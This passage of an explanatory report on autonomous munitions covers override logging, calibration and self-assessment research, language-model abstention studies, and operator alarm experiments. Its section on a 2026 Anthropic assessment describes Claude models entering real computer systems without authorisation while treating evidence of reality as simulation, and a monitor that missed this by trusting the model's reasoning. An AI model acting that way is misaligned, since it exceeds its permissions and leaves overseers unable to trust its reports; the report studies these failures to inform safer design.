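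Their override is also dangerous because it reverses whatever the governor currently decides. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator uses the override to stop the weapon. If the governor then detects a hospital and forbids the attack, an override that is still on would turn that prohibition into permission to fire. The software would have to cancel the override whenever the governor's decision changes, or require the two keys again. Separate commands for "stop" and "permit" would avoid the problem altogether.

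When an override succeeds, the system automatically sends a message to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin told the science writer Hyman that the message to the lawyers would "hopefully" discourage soldiers from illegal attacks, but he did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the design. In the published trial of the responsibility advisor, an experimenter played an inexperienced user in two scenarios, and the software displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions. The trial does not show whether soldiers would be deterred. Arkin and colleagues left for further experiments the question of whether such advice makes people follow the laws of war more closely.

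The record is of little use if the operator can delete it. One protection is to give each log entry a short code calculated from its contents and the code of the entry before it. Changing or removing an old entry makes every later code wrong. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the system must regularly send the latest code to a computer elsewhere. The munition destroys itself when it hits, and jamming may cut its radio link, so the launcher should record the order, the user's identity and the stated reason before releasing the munition.

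The attack on the family's house might pass every automatic check, because the officer has valid credentials and the house is inside the approved zone and carries no emblem. The log would keep his claim that the house was a command post, along with any images the munition sent back. Investigators could compare the two only after the strike.

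## Tests of whether AI systems can report their own limits

A separate monitor that checks for tanks needs software about as complex as the munition's own. An alternative is to have the recognition software report on its own reliability, since it already runs on board and has all the data. It can give a numerical confidence for a single answer, such as "tank, 90 per cent", or a verbal statement of its competence at a task under certain conditions, for example that recognition works well over grass in daylight and poorly over snow.

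A number can change with every image, and other software can act on it immediately. A verbal statement can reach the operator before launch and explain what is wrong. But testers can check a statement only if it is specific enough to be false, such as "right about fewer than 70 per cent of vehicles over snow". "Recognition may be degraded" is too vague to test because it is almost never wrong.

### Calibration

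A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 identifications made at 90 per cent confidence, about 90 should be correct. The standard deviation of the number correct is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3, so 85 correct answers could be bad luck, but 70 would show that the system is overconfident.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, use a common summary called the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, then averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

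ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a munition gives 60 answers at 90 per cent confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 60 per cent confidence, of which 24 are right. The first group is 80 per cent accurate, 10 points below its stated confidence, and the second is 60 per cent accurate, which matches its stated confidence. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

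A network can have no calibration error and still give the operator no way to pick out its mistakes. This happens if it is right about 84 of 100 images and reports 84 per cent confidence for every one. Suppose a second network reports 95 per cent for 80 images and is right about 76 of them, and reports 40 per cent for the other 20 and is right about 8. It is just as well calibrated, but far more informative because its lower confidence marks the images it is more likely to get wrong. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the average squared gap between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the first network scores 0.134 and the second 0.086.

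In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested whether neural networks stay calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy, when the data changes. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, at five strengths each, and both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling, a popular remedy that adjusts a network's confidence to match its accuracy on a set of familiar images, worked on similar images, but its calibration error rose sharply under strong distortion. Ensembles performed best under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. When networks that read digits received images of other things, most methods still gave confident answers.

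When the munition shows its operator a confidence of 90 per cent, it might be right 90 times out of 100 over summer fields but only 60 times out of 100 over snow.

### DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme

DARPA (2019) announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme (CAML) because autonomous systems could not tell people in real time when weather or lighting affected the systems' competence. According to DARPA's *CAML* page, the new systems were meant to track the abilities they had learned, the conditions in which they had learned them, the strategies they used and the situations those strategies suited. Commanders could then choose a machine for a task and decide how much autonomy to give it. The programme is now complete.

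BAE Systems, a defence company, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built software called MindfuL for the programme. The first version, delivered in July 2020, could detect an environment outside the system's training, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*. Defence Online gives two examples of messages that users would see. In one, the system has made 1,000 runs past obstacles in sunny, dry conditions, with more than 99 per cent accuracy. In the other, it has made only 100 runs in rain, with 80 per cent accuracy, and the message ends "manual override recommended".

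The rain message is better than a bare percentage because it includes the amount of evidence. With 80 successes in 100 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 87 per cent. The message also includes advice, but the message helps only if the software has correctly identified the rain.

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports results for a simulated self-driving car whose network estimated the distance to obstacles. The car had to manoeuvre if an obstacle was within 8 metres. The researchers generated 80,000 images in conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night, and used half to train the network. A second model then learned which conditions affected the network's performance.

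The second model also predicted the network's "strategy", meaning a group of similar activity patterns inside it. If the network normally shows one pattern in darkness but responds to a dark image with a pattern seen only in sunshine, it is probably handling the image wrongly. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it would suit a weapon in flight.

| Measure | What it tests | Result |
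|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the system identifies the conditions that affect competence | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Whether it predicts the network's strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a range of likely ones |
| Fidelity | Whether performance falls within the predicted band | 80% for a short summary, 99% with full detail |

In the fidelity test, the system predicted performance well when it used all the detail it had learned, but noticeably worse when it summarised over a few combinations of conditions. This is a problem for simple alerts, because the summary is closer to what an operator could read in seconds. The test was a simulation, and the engineers chose its conditions. Planer and Sierchio describe a fourth measure, reliability, which is how often the network meets the operator's requirements, but they give no figure for it. Coverage and fidelity alone do not show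 whether the warnings would have prevented any collisions.

### Robots that revise their forecasts

A robot can also produce a verbal statement by simulating the task. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had a robot run 100 simulated trips before each real one and convert the results into one of five phrases, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. In an online experiment with 155 people, teams failed less often with these reports than without them.

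A forecast made before departure goes out of date when conditions change. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), DARPA-funded work by Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, a simulated delivery robot therefore repeated its forecast whenever its observations became too surprising. The surprise index is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed, so a low value means a big surprise. For example, the robot might expect to see no craters with a probability of 50 per cent, one with 30 per cent, two with 16 per cent and three with 4 per cent. If it sees two, only three craters would have been less likely, so the index is 4 per cent. This is below the 5 per cent threshold, so the robot runs its simulations again.

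The researchers moved the obstacles without updating the robot's map. Across 100 attempts in each condition, a robot that revised its forecast made significantly more deliveries than one that relied on its first forecast. When the obstacles stayed put, the two did equally well. In a second test, the robot's reported confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished.

These are good results for self-reporting, but the test conditions favored the robot because, apart from the obstacles, its internal simulation exactly matched the world it moved in. The munition has no such model of how its network performs over snow, so it could detect that the ground looks different and still predict a successful attack.

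*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) presents a method for machines to assess their own competence, but notes that such self-assessment is not necessarily meant to change what the machine does. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) use self-assessment to decide how much autonomy a robot should have at each moment.

### Language models and missing information

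Language models answer in words, so researchers can test directly whether the models decline unanswerable questions. Most weapons still run on written rules, and the results below, which are included for comparison, do not come from tests of weapons.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions rested on false premises or had no known answer. Others left out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. For three sets of mathematics and science questions, the researchers deleted the background information and kept only the final question. A model passed if it expressed uncertainty, asked for the missing fact or declined to answer.

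The models did almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never abstained on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science. The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. An instruction describing when to abstain helped. Another language model marked the answers and agreed with human judgement 88 per cent of the time, so small differences between the models' scores mean little.

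Those models are now old, but work from 2026 has found the same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* that leading models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 per cent of questions with missing information. Training one open model to abstain raised its rate from 21.1 to 63.6 per cent. After training, its reasoning mentioned the missing information in 77.8 per cent of cases, so in at least 14 per cent it noted the problem and answered anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also finds that models identify missing information early in their reasoning, and attributes their poor abstention to their reasoning training.

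A high abstention rate can also be misleading. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the correct answer among the options and then with a wrong one in its place. With the correct answer present, abstention ranged from 0 per cent for one ChatGPT model to 63 per cent for another. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the change was statistically significant for just two models. The most cautious model may have been right to abstain if it did not know the subject, but the small change means that its abstentions gave little indication of whether a correct option existed.

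### Models that took real systems for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error gave the models real internet access. The models had many chances to notice the error and alert someone.

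The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers later showed the evidence from that run, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems, whereas the model's written reasoning during the run had clearly labelled about 1 per cent as real. That reasoning often described signs of a real system as proof of a very elaborate simulation.

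The researchers also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to its plan, up to about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. The rate later fell close to zero for much of the run. Stronger evidence changed what the model reported more than what it did. At one decision point, such evidence raised the share of responses saying the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but did not significantly change the model's actions. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real made the model abandon its route every time, and in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

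An early version of another model, Claude Opus 4.6, did try to stop. It had accidentally made its task impossible and used a command meant to end the run, but a second configuration error had disabled the command. During the run, it tried to give up seven more times and also entered an outside system. The model's self-report worked, but it did not end the run. An operator's abort order would fail in the same way if the munition could not accept one.

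A planning system could fail in a similar way if its briefing wrongly described an area as free of civilians. If evidence of civilians appeared later, the system might find another explanation for it instead of doubting the briefing. A weapon's recognition network would not fail in quite this way, because it does not reason about simulations.

### Why self-reports fail

A fault can corrupt a system's report of its behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. In the Anthropic case, the model could interpret the evidence correctly only without the history of the run, and its self-reports depended on that history. The delivery robot gave useful reports because the change was outside the robot, and its sensors and simulation still worked. The objection therefore applies to faults that reach the reporting software. For example, a munition that can report a low battery may not be able to report that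 its own recognition is wrong.

One remedy is an independent monitor with its own sensors. The experiment with fresh copies suggests a cheaper one, which is to show a second copy of the software the recent data but not the history or the mission briefing. This would not help if the fault were in the trained network, since both copies would share it. The second copy would also need to raise few false alarms during genuine exercises.

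Models can also stay confident when the data change. Ovadia and colleagues showed this for images, and the small shift in the Arctic test suggests the same for language models. This does not always happen, since ensembles lost less of their calibration and the delivery robot's confidence moved in the right direction. Engineers can measure calibration separately for grass, snow, rain and night, and have the display show "not tested" for any condition without figures. That label would be more informative to an operator than a confidence of 90 per cent carried over from summer.

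An attacker who controls a munition's software can make it transmit "no fault" whatever it is doing. None of the experiments above involved tampering, so this argument rests on logic, but Anthropic found a related weakness in one of its own monitors. The monitor read the model's written reasoning along with its actions, and flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions in the Mythos 5 run because the model had described everything as simulated in its reasoning. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in their first public account, in July, which relied on the model's description of a simulation. They later wrote that they should not have drawn such strong conclusions from it.

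A monitor should assess the weapon's actions and raw sensor data before it receives any explanation from the weapon. A separate chip can check the software's digital signature, and the control station can treat a missing health report as a fault.

Training may reward a system more for finishing a task than for stopping. Suppose a system gets 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing then has a higher expected score than abstaining, even with a 10 per cent chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, answering beats abstaining only when the chance p of being right satisfies p − 4(1 − p) > 0, which means p must be above 80 per cent.

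The evidence for this explanation is fairly strong in language models. Kirichenko and colleagues examined one model at successive stages of training and found that it abstained less often after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Anthropic's evidence is more mixed. The company found mild forms of the same biased reasoning during training, but they did not become more common as it continued, and the company could not identify a single cause.

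Changing the reward helps. Gu and colleagues trained models to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop at once if it is not. The models then abstained nearly every time they detected that a question was unanswerable, but they still answered the unanswerable questions they failed to detect. The main reward gives 1 point for abstaining correctly, deducts 1 for abstaining on an answerable question and gives nothing for a wrong answer. For a model that gets 90 per cent of answerable questions right, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the chance that information is missing exceeds about 66 per cent. That threshold may suit a chatbot, but a weapon should stop at a much lower level of doubt.

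Anthropic's remedy is to train models on deliberately impossible tasks and reward them only for accepting failure. It compared two versions of Mythos 5 that had branched from the same point in training. The version trained on more of these tasks had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released version, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Anthropic had left early versions of the tasks out of the released model's training, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. Weapon developers could be tempted to leave out similar training if munitions that report their limits more often also complete fewer missions in trials.

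Giving a system a safe way to stop also matters. In another incident, researchers reran an internal Anthropic model with one added instruction that allowed it to end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. It did so every time within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline. When they restarted it from a later point, after it had considered whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time.

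### Inserted faults and the value of an all-clear

Testers can measure how reliable a system's self-reports are by inserting a fault and comparing its reports with those from runs without one. Deleting a dog's weight, removing the right answer and moving a robot's obstacles all use this method. For the munition, engineers could frost the lens, delay the images or replace summer scenes with snow, and leave an equal number of flights unchanged. If the software reports a problem on 68 of 100 faulty flights and 63 of 100 normal ones, its reports are nearly worthless. Reports on 40 faulty flights and 1 normal one would be much more useful, although the software would miss more faults.

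The method covers only faults that testers think to insert, and a system trained on the same faults may learn to recognise the test. The results also depend on how realistic the test is. In Anthropic's simulated versions of the incidents, newer Claude models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and when they did take them, their reasoning described the setting as simulated. That description was correct, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

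Even when software reports its own faults fairly well, its alarms are much more informative than its silence. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 flights have a serious fault, and that the software reports half of them and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. It sends 149 alarms, of which 50 are real, so an alarm raises the chance of a fault from 1 per cent to about 34 per cent. The absence of an alarm lowers it only to about 0.5 per cent. A sensible rule would let a self-report stop an attack but never let it cancel an alert from an independent monitor. An attacker who controlled the reports could still use that rule to keep a weapon from firing.

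## Experiments on how operators respond to alerts

Researchers use "reliance" for trusting that nothing is wrong while an alarm is silent, and "compliance" for acting when it sounds. An operator who relies fully on the munition's snow detector does not study the camera picture while the detector is quiet, and one who complies fully stops all other tasks when it goes off.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) takes a prediction based on this distinction from earlier work by Meyer. Misses should weaken reliance, because the operator has to watch for problems the alarm didn't detect and so neglects other work. False alarms should weaken compliance, so the operator reacts to alerts late or not at all.

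### Misses and false alarms in simulated drone control

Dixon and Wickens tested the prediction in a study published in 2006. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes the experiment. Pilots flew a simulated drone through a series of waypoints, searched for targets on the way and watched four gauges for system failures. The gauges had green and red zones, so pilots could check them at a glance. An alarm sounded when the software registered a failure, whether or not one had occurred.

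*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists the participants as pilots and students and gives the alarms' reliability as 80 or 64 per cent. Of the two versions at 64 per cent, one caught 94 per cent of failures but a third of its alarms were false, while the other caught 67 per cent of failures and 6 per cent of its alarms were false.

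As predicted, more misses affected only reliance. More false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance, but the measures of the pilots' other work were too insensitive to confirm this. In Rein and colleagues' figures, people did worse with a 64 per cent alarm than with no alarm in all four comparisons, and two of the differences were statistically significant. None of the differences between the 80 per cent alarm and no alarm was significant.

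Wickens and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 39 student pilots and an eye tracker. Each pilot had no alarm, a perfect one, or one of two alarms that were 60 per cent reliable. Over ten system failures, one of the imperfect alarms gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three. The researchers told the pilots whether their alarm was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect. Some failures came while a pilot was only steering, and others while the pilot was inspecting a target.

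| Alarm | Failures noticed when busy | Average response when busy | Average response when not busy | Share of time spent looking at gauges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 7.2 s | 13% |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s | 2.2 s | 6% |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 3.0 s | 11% |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 3.4 s | 19% |

When the pilots were not busy, they noticed every failure, and any alarm made them faster. When they were busy, they did worse with either imperfect alarm than with no alarm. In the eye-tracking data, busy pilots first looked at the gauges about 4 seconds after an alarm if theirs was perfect or prone to misses, but after 16 seconds if it was prone to false alarms. They then took about another 7 seconds to make sure the failure was real. With about ten pilots in each group and only ten failures per pilot, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the delay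 from false alarms is large.

Dixon and colleagues then had 32 students keep a drifting ball on target with a joystick while monitoring a harder gauge, which took mental arithmetic to read. A failure occurred in half of the 80 scored trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 normal trials. Another never gave a false alarm but sounded for only 8 of the 40 failures.

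Students with the second alarm caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed, and overall they detected failures about as well as students with no alarm. Those who had the false alarms did significantly worse. They were not ignoring the alarm, since they responded to 93 per cent of the true alarms, but they also accepted 35 per cent of the false ones as real. Even before any alarm had sounded in a trial, they steered worse than students with a perfect alarm, apparently because they were checking the gauge. They had no reason to check it, since their alarm never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damage reliance as well as compliance and do more harm overall than misses.

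The munition's operators would have even less reason to hurry than the participants in this experiment. Here 56 per cent of the false-alarm-prone system's alarms were true (40 of 72), whereas the earlier base-rate calculation gave only about 16 per cent for a good detector of rare conditions.

Distrust can also spread from one alarm to another. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight, each with its own alarm and its own level of reliability. Participants formed a single impression of the whole system instead of judging each alarm separately. Frequent false alarms from a snow detector could therefore slow an operator's response to a very reliable alarm for a jammed motor.

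### How reliable an alarm has to be

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon tried to find the point at which an imperfect aid becomes worse than none. Rein and colleagues explain the method. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each one as 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no clear difference. A few comparisons between several levels of reliability scored 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line to the scores. It crossed zero at a reliability of 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77. Reliability here is the share of all cases in which the aid is right:

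reliability = (true alarms + correct silences) ÷ all cases

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Instead of scoring each result by its statistical significance, which depends heavily on the number of participants, they used the size of the effect in standard deviations. Their line was

effect = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at about 65 per cent. An aid that is right 80 per cent of the time would improve performance by about one standard deviation, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time would lower it by about 0.4.

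The two estimates agree, but the new one is imprecise and depends on two studies. Its confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in results. Only two of the 12 studies, the 2006 drone study and the published version of the experiment with the difficult gauge, found any harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that the other ten studies alone would give no crossing point.

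The measure also works poorly for rare events, because it counts each correct silence as a success. The FAA's software for predicting conflicts between aircraft scored above 65 per cent when the analysts included a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly ignored, and below 65 per cent when they left out all such pairs. In the base-rate example, the munition's detector classified about 95 per cent of images correctly, far above either threshold, but most of its alerts were false. Rein and colleagues also tried the share of alarms that are true, which is closer to what an operator experiences, but found no dependable link with performance in their small set of studies. Neither 65 nor 70 per cent is therefore a safe pass mark for a weapon's alerts.

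### Automation bias and experience with AI

Operators can also show automation bias, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* as a person's tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This bias can lead operators to favour the system's output even when other information contradicts it. They may accept a wrong recommendation (excessive compliance) or overlook a problem because no alarm has sounded (excessive reliance).

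In September 2026 CNN reported that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an entirely false intelligence report, written by an analyst who had used AI. Military aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the mistake. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but CNN did not report how the analyst had used the AI or whether there was any contrary evidence.

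*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten test rounds. In each test round, they had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden.

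In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer; in the rest, their first answer stood. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which Horowitz and Kahn described as having completed extensive testing and training or as still going through it. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, measured by their knowledge of it, their familiarity with it and whether they had used it. The statistical model's estimates were 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding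 of it.

Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. A low rate of changing answers could mean healthy scepticism or a refusal to take good advice. A separate analysis gives some support to healthy scepticism. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share who used the AI's advice correctly rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased.

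The figure for the most experienced people is less certain than the size of the sample suggests. Three-quarters of the responses came from people who scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 16 per cent is an estimate for a small group at the far end of a fitted curve. Horowitz and Kahn also could not assign AI experience at random, and people who have it may differ in other ways. Still, an armed force that gives its operators a one-day introduction to AI should check afterwards whether they have become better at spotting wrong advice or only more willing to follow advice.

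### A trial with military aviators

Experienced professionals may not adjust their use of automation to how well it works either. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. In four sessions of about five minutes, each aviator had to track a target, answer radio calls, monitor systems and manage resources at once. Aviators could hand any of these tasks to automation, either on their own initiative or after a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped. The automation was 70 per cent accurate in two sessions and 90 per cent accurate in the other two.

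The aviators used the automation about equally often at both levels. How much they said they trusted it did not predict how much they used it, but they were more likely to follow a prompt when they felt overloaded. Their workload ratings averaged about 21 when they accepted prompts and 16 when they did not.

With only 17 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability, and five minutes may be too short for participants to notice the difference between 70 and 90 per cent reliability. Accepting help with a task is also different from stopping an attack. But the results suggest that a developer who asks operators whether they trust an alert will learn little about how they will respond to it. The effect of workload is also concerning, because an overloaded operator may accept a wrong suggestion as readily as a right one.

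### Remote operators of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer evidence from outside the laboratory. According to Cummings, every company that runs them depends on remote operators, even after years of development. Some operators interpret a scene for the car and tell it how to move, while others drive it from a remote cockpit. Cummings therefore describes all self-driving as "human-assisted driving". The paper doesn't report how quickly these people take over or how many cars each one supervises, so it gives armed forces no staffing ratio to copy. Cummings notes that the companies compete too fiercely to share what they learn.

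The ratio matters because an operator with more munitions is more likely to be busy when an alert arrives. If each munition sends an alert every five minutes on average and the operator needs 12 seconds to deal with one, each munition takes up 4 per cent of the operator's time. With three munitions, about 8 per cent of alerts will arrive while the operator is busy with another munition (1 − 0.96²). With ten, about 31 per cent will (1 − 0.96⁹).

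This assumes that alerts arrive independently, but ten munitions over the same snowfield may all send alerts at once. The operator would reach the last one after 108 seconds. A ratio that works on an ordinary day could therefore fail in the conditions the alerts are meant for.

Cummings argues that weapons move too fast for people to oversee them meaningfully, so she does not propose remote supervision for them. Instead, she argues that states that want AI in weapons need "meaningful human certification". People would judge the system before its use, based on much better testing, on physical ranges as well as in simulation.

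The argument about speed is strong for a missile or the last seconds of a dive, but weaker for a munition that circles for half an hour before it selects a target. Certification also cannot entirely replace alerts, because it covers only the conditions tested.

Cars also differ from weapons in other ways. A car that can't interpret its surroundings can often stop and wait for help, but a munition in a dive keeps moving. Nobody normally jams the car's radio link. The car's operator has to find a safe path, which is usually visible on camera, while the weapon's operator may have to decide whether the people in a vehicle are soldiers.

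### Ten seconds to stop an attack

Suppose the munition is 500 metres from a vehicle and flying straight at it at 50 metres a second when it sends an alert. The munition will hit in 10 seconds. Suppose also that the radio link delays each message by one second.

The munition needs time to turn away after an abort. With the turning radius of 255 metres used earlier, a munition that begins turning 100 metres from the vehicle passes only about 20 metres to one side of it. To pass 50 metres to one side, it has to begin turning about 150 metres away, or three seconds before it would have hit.

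| Step | Time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| The alert reaches the operator | 1 s | 50 m |
| The operator understands it and decides | 5 s | 250 m |
| The abort order reaches the munition | 1 s | 50 m |
| The munition turns away | 3 s | 150 m |

The operator has five seconds to respond. In the simulator of Wickens and colleagues, pilots who were not busy responded within that time on average, whatever kind of alarm they had. Busy pilots with a perfect alarm took 4.8 seconds on average, so many of their responses must have been too slow. Busy pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 23.3 seconds. To allow for a delay that long, the alert would have to come about 1,400 metres from the target instead of 500.

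The operator would probably take even longer than this, because the pilots only had to confirm that a gauge was in the red, whereas the operator has to judge whether the shape in the snow is a tank or a farm trailer. A munition that could disarm its warhead instead of turning away might save two of the three seconds at the end, but it would still crash into whatever was in front of it.

The time budget also affects whether a detector should wait for repeated detections before it sends an alert. The three checks over separate ground described earlier add four seconds. If they made the alarm nearly perfect, a busy operator might respond in 4.8 seconds instead of 23.3, so the checks would save about 14 seconds overall. The whole process would still take almost 14 seconds (4 + 4.8 + 5), and the munition in this example has only 10.

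### Four designs for an alert

Designers can try to make better use of those few seconds by changing what the alert contains, or what happens if nobody answers it.

| Design | Alert over the snow | Have researchers tested it with people? |
|---|---|---|
| Graded certainty | "Unfamiliar ground: 80 per cent certain" | Yes, in a laboratory detection task |
| Stated reason | "Snow: no snow images in training" | Not in the experiments described here |
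| Suggested action | "Abort recommended" | Related forms, with aircraft pictures and flight tasks |
| Stop unless approved | "Aborting in 5 seconds unless you approve" | Not in the experiments described here |

**Graded certainty** could let an operator react quickly to a strong warning and check a weak one. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports a test in which people made poor use of an aid that offered this. They had to decide whether a signal was present, and the aid gave them its own judgement and an estimate of how certain it was. On its own, the aid would have been right about 93 per cent of the time if it made misses and false alarms equally often. People using it did almost as badly as the least efficient model for combining two opinions predicts, and pairs of people worked together much more efficiently. The experiment compared people with and without the aid,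 so it does not show whether they would have done worse with a plain yes or no.

**A stated reason** might shorten the roughly 7 seconds that pilots spent confirming an alarm after looking at the gauges. If the reason is "snow", the operator knows what to look for in the picture and can confirm it at a glance, but must still judge whether the software has misidentified the vehicle, which is harder. A plausible reason could also make a false alarm more convincing. Background information about an adviser seems to have little effect, since Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers only about two percentage points more often when the AI was described as thoroughly tested than when it was described as still in testing.

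An alert that suggests an action saves the operator from working out what to do. In the experiments of Horowitz and Kahn and of Ranes and colleagues, whether people followed a suggestion did not always depend on how good it was. Since a wrong "continue" can do far more harm than a wrong "abort", an interface could recommend aborting but never continuing.

**Stopping unless someone approves** means that an unanswered alert ends the attack instead of letting it continue. Suppose that 100 alerts arrive, 20 real and 80 false, and the operator answers half of each kind in time, always correctly. If the munition continues by default, 10 attacks go ahead despite a real problem. If it stops by default, none do, but 40 attacks end because of unanswered false alarms. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the weapon is for, as it does with MinAI's refusals.

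The great advantage of this design in a 10-second window is that it is safe even if the operator is slow. The F-16's ground-collision system uses the same principle in flight, acting without waiting for the pilot. The design's weak point is the approval step, because an operator who has dismissed 40 false alarms may approve the next attack by reflex. We can't tell from the tests of busy pilots how common that would be, because none of them included an approval button. A useful experiment would give the same operators all four designs with the same mixture of real and false alerts, and count wrong attacks and lost attacks separately.

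### From the simulator to combat

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn defend using ordinary adults by arguing that aircraft identification is a job for fairly junior personnel, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. This argument is reasonable for a new task that anyone can learn in five rounds, but less convincing for an air-defence crew with years of drills, because training can make a crew more or less inclined to rely on automation. Horowitz and Kahn mention the Patriot missile crews of 2003, whose established practice favoured the automatic settings.

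Failures were also far more common in the laboratory than they would be in service. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment encountered a failure in every second trial, and the researchers had told them what kind of mistake their alarm would make. A weapon's operator may go months without a real alert and then get one of an unexpected kind, which an experiment lasting one afternoon cannot reproduce.

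Mistakes in these experiments hurt no one. When a student missed a failure, the screen flashed red. An operator in combat may be exhausted and under fire, and may believe that stopping the weapon will cost the lives of others in their unit. Ranes and colleagues tested military aviators but, to get clean measurements, excluded anyone who had drunk coffee in the previous 16 hours. It is hard to say which way combat would shift the results, because an operator could abort sooner for fear of hitting civilians or later for fear of the enemy.

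Armed forces could fill part of this gap in peacetime by inserting real and false alerts into ordinary exercises over several months. They would use unarmed munitions, not tell crews when to expect alerts, and record how long each response takes. This would show how tired crews respond to rare alerts, but not how they respond when an enemy has learned to trigger alerts on purpose.

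## Accident inquiries into air-defence weapons

Accident inquiries examine how trained crews used live weapons, often in combat, under conditions that no laboratory can reproduce. Air-defence weapons provide some of the best-documented cases because armed forces have run them on automatic or nearly automatic settings for decades. None of the weapons described below relied on a neural network.

### The clock error at Dhahran, 1991

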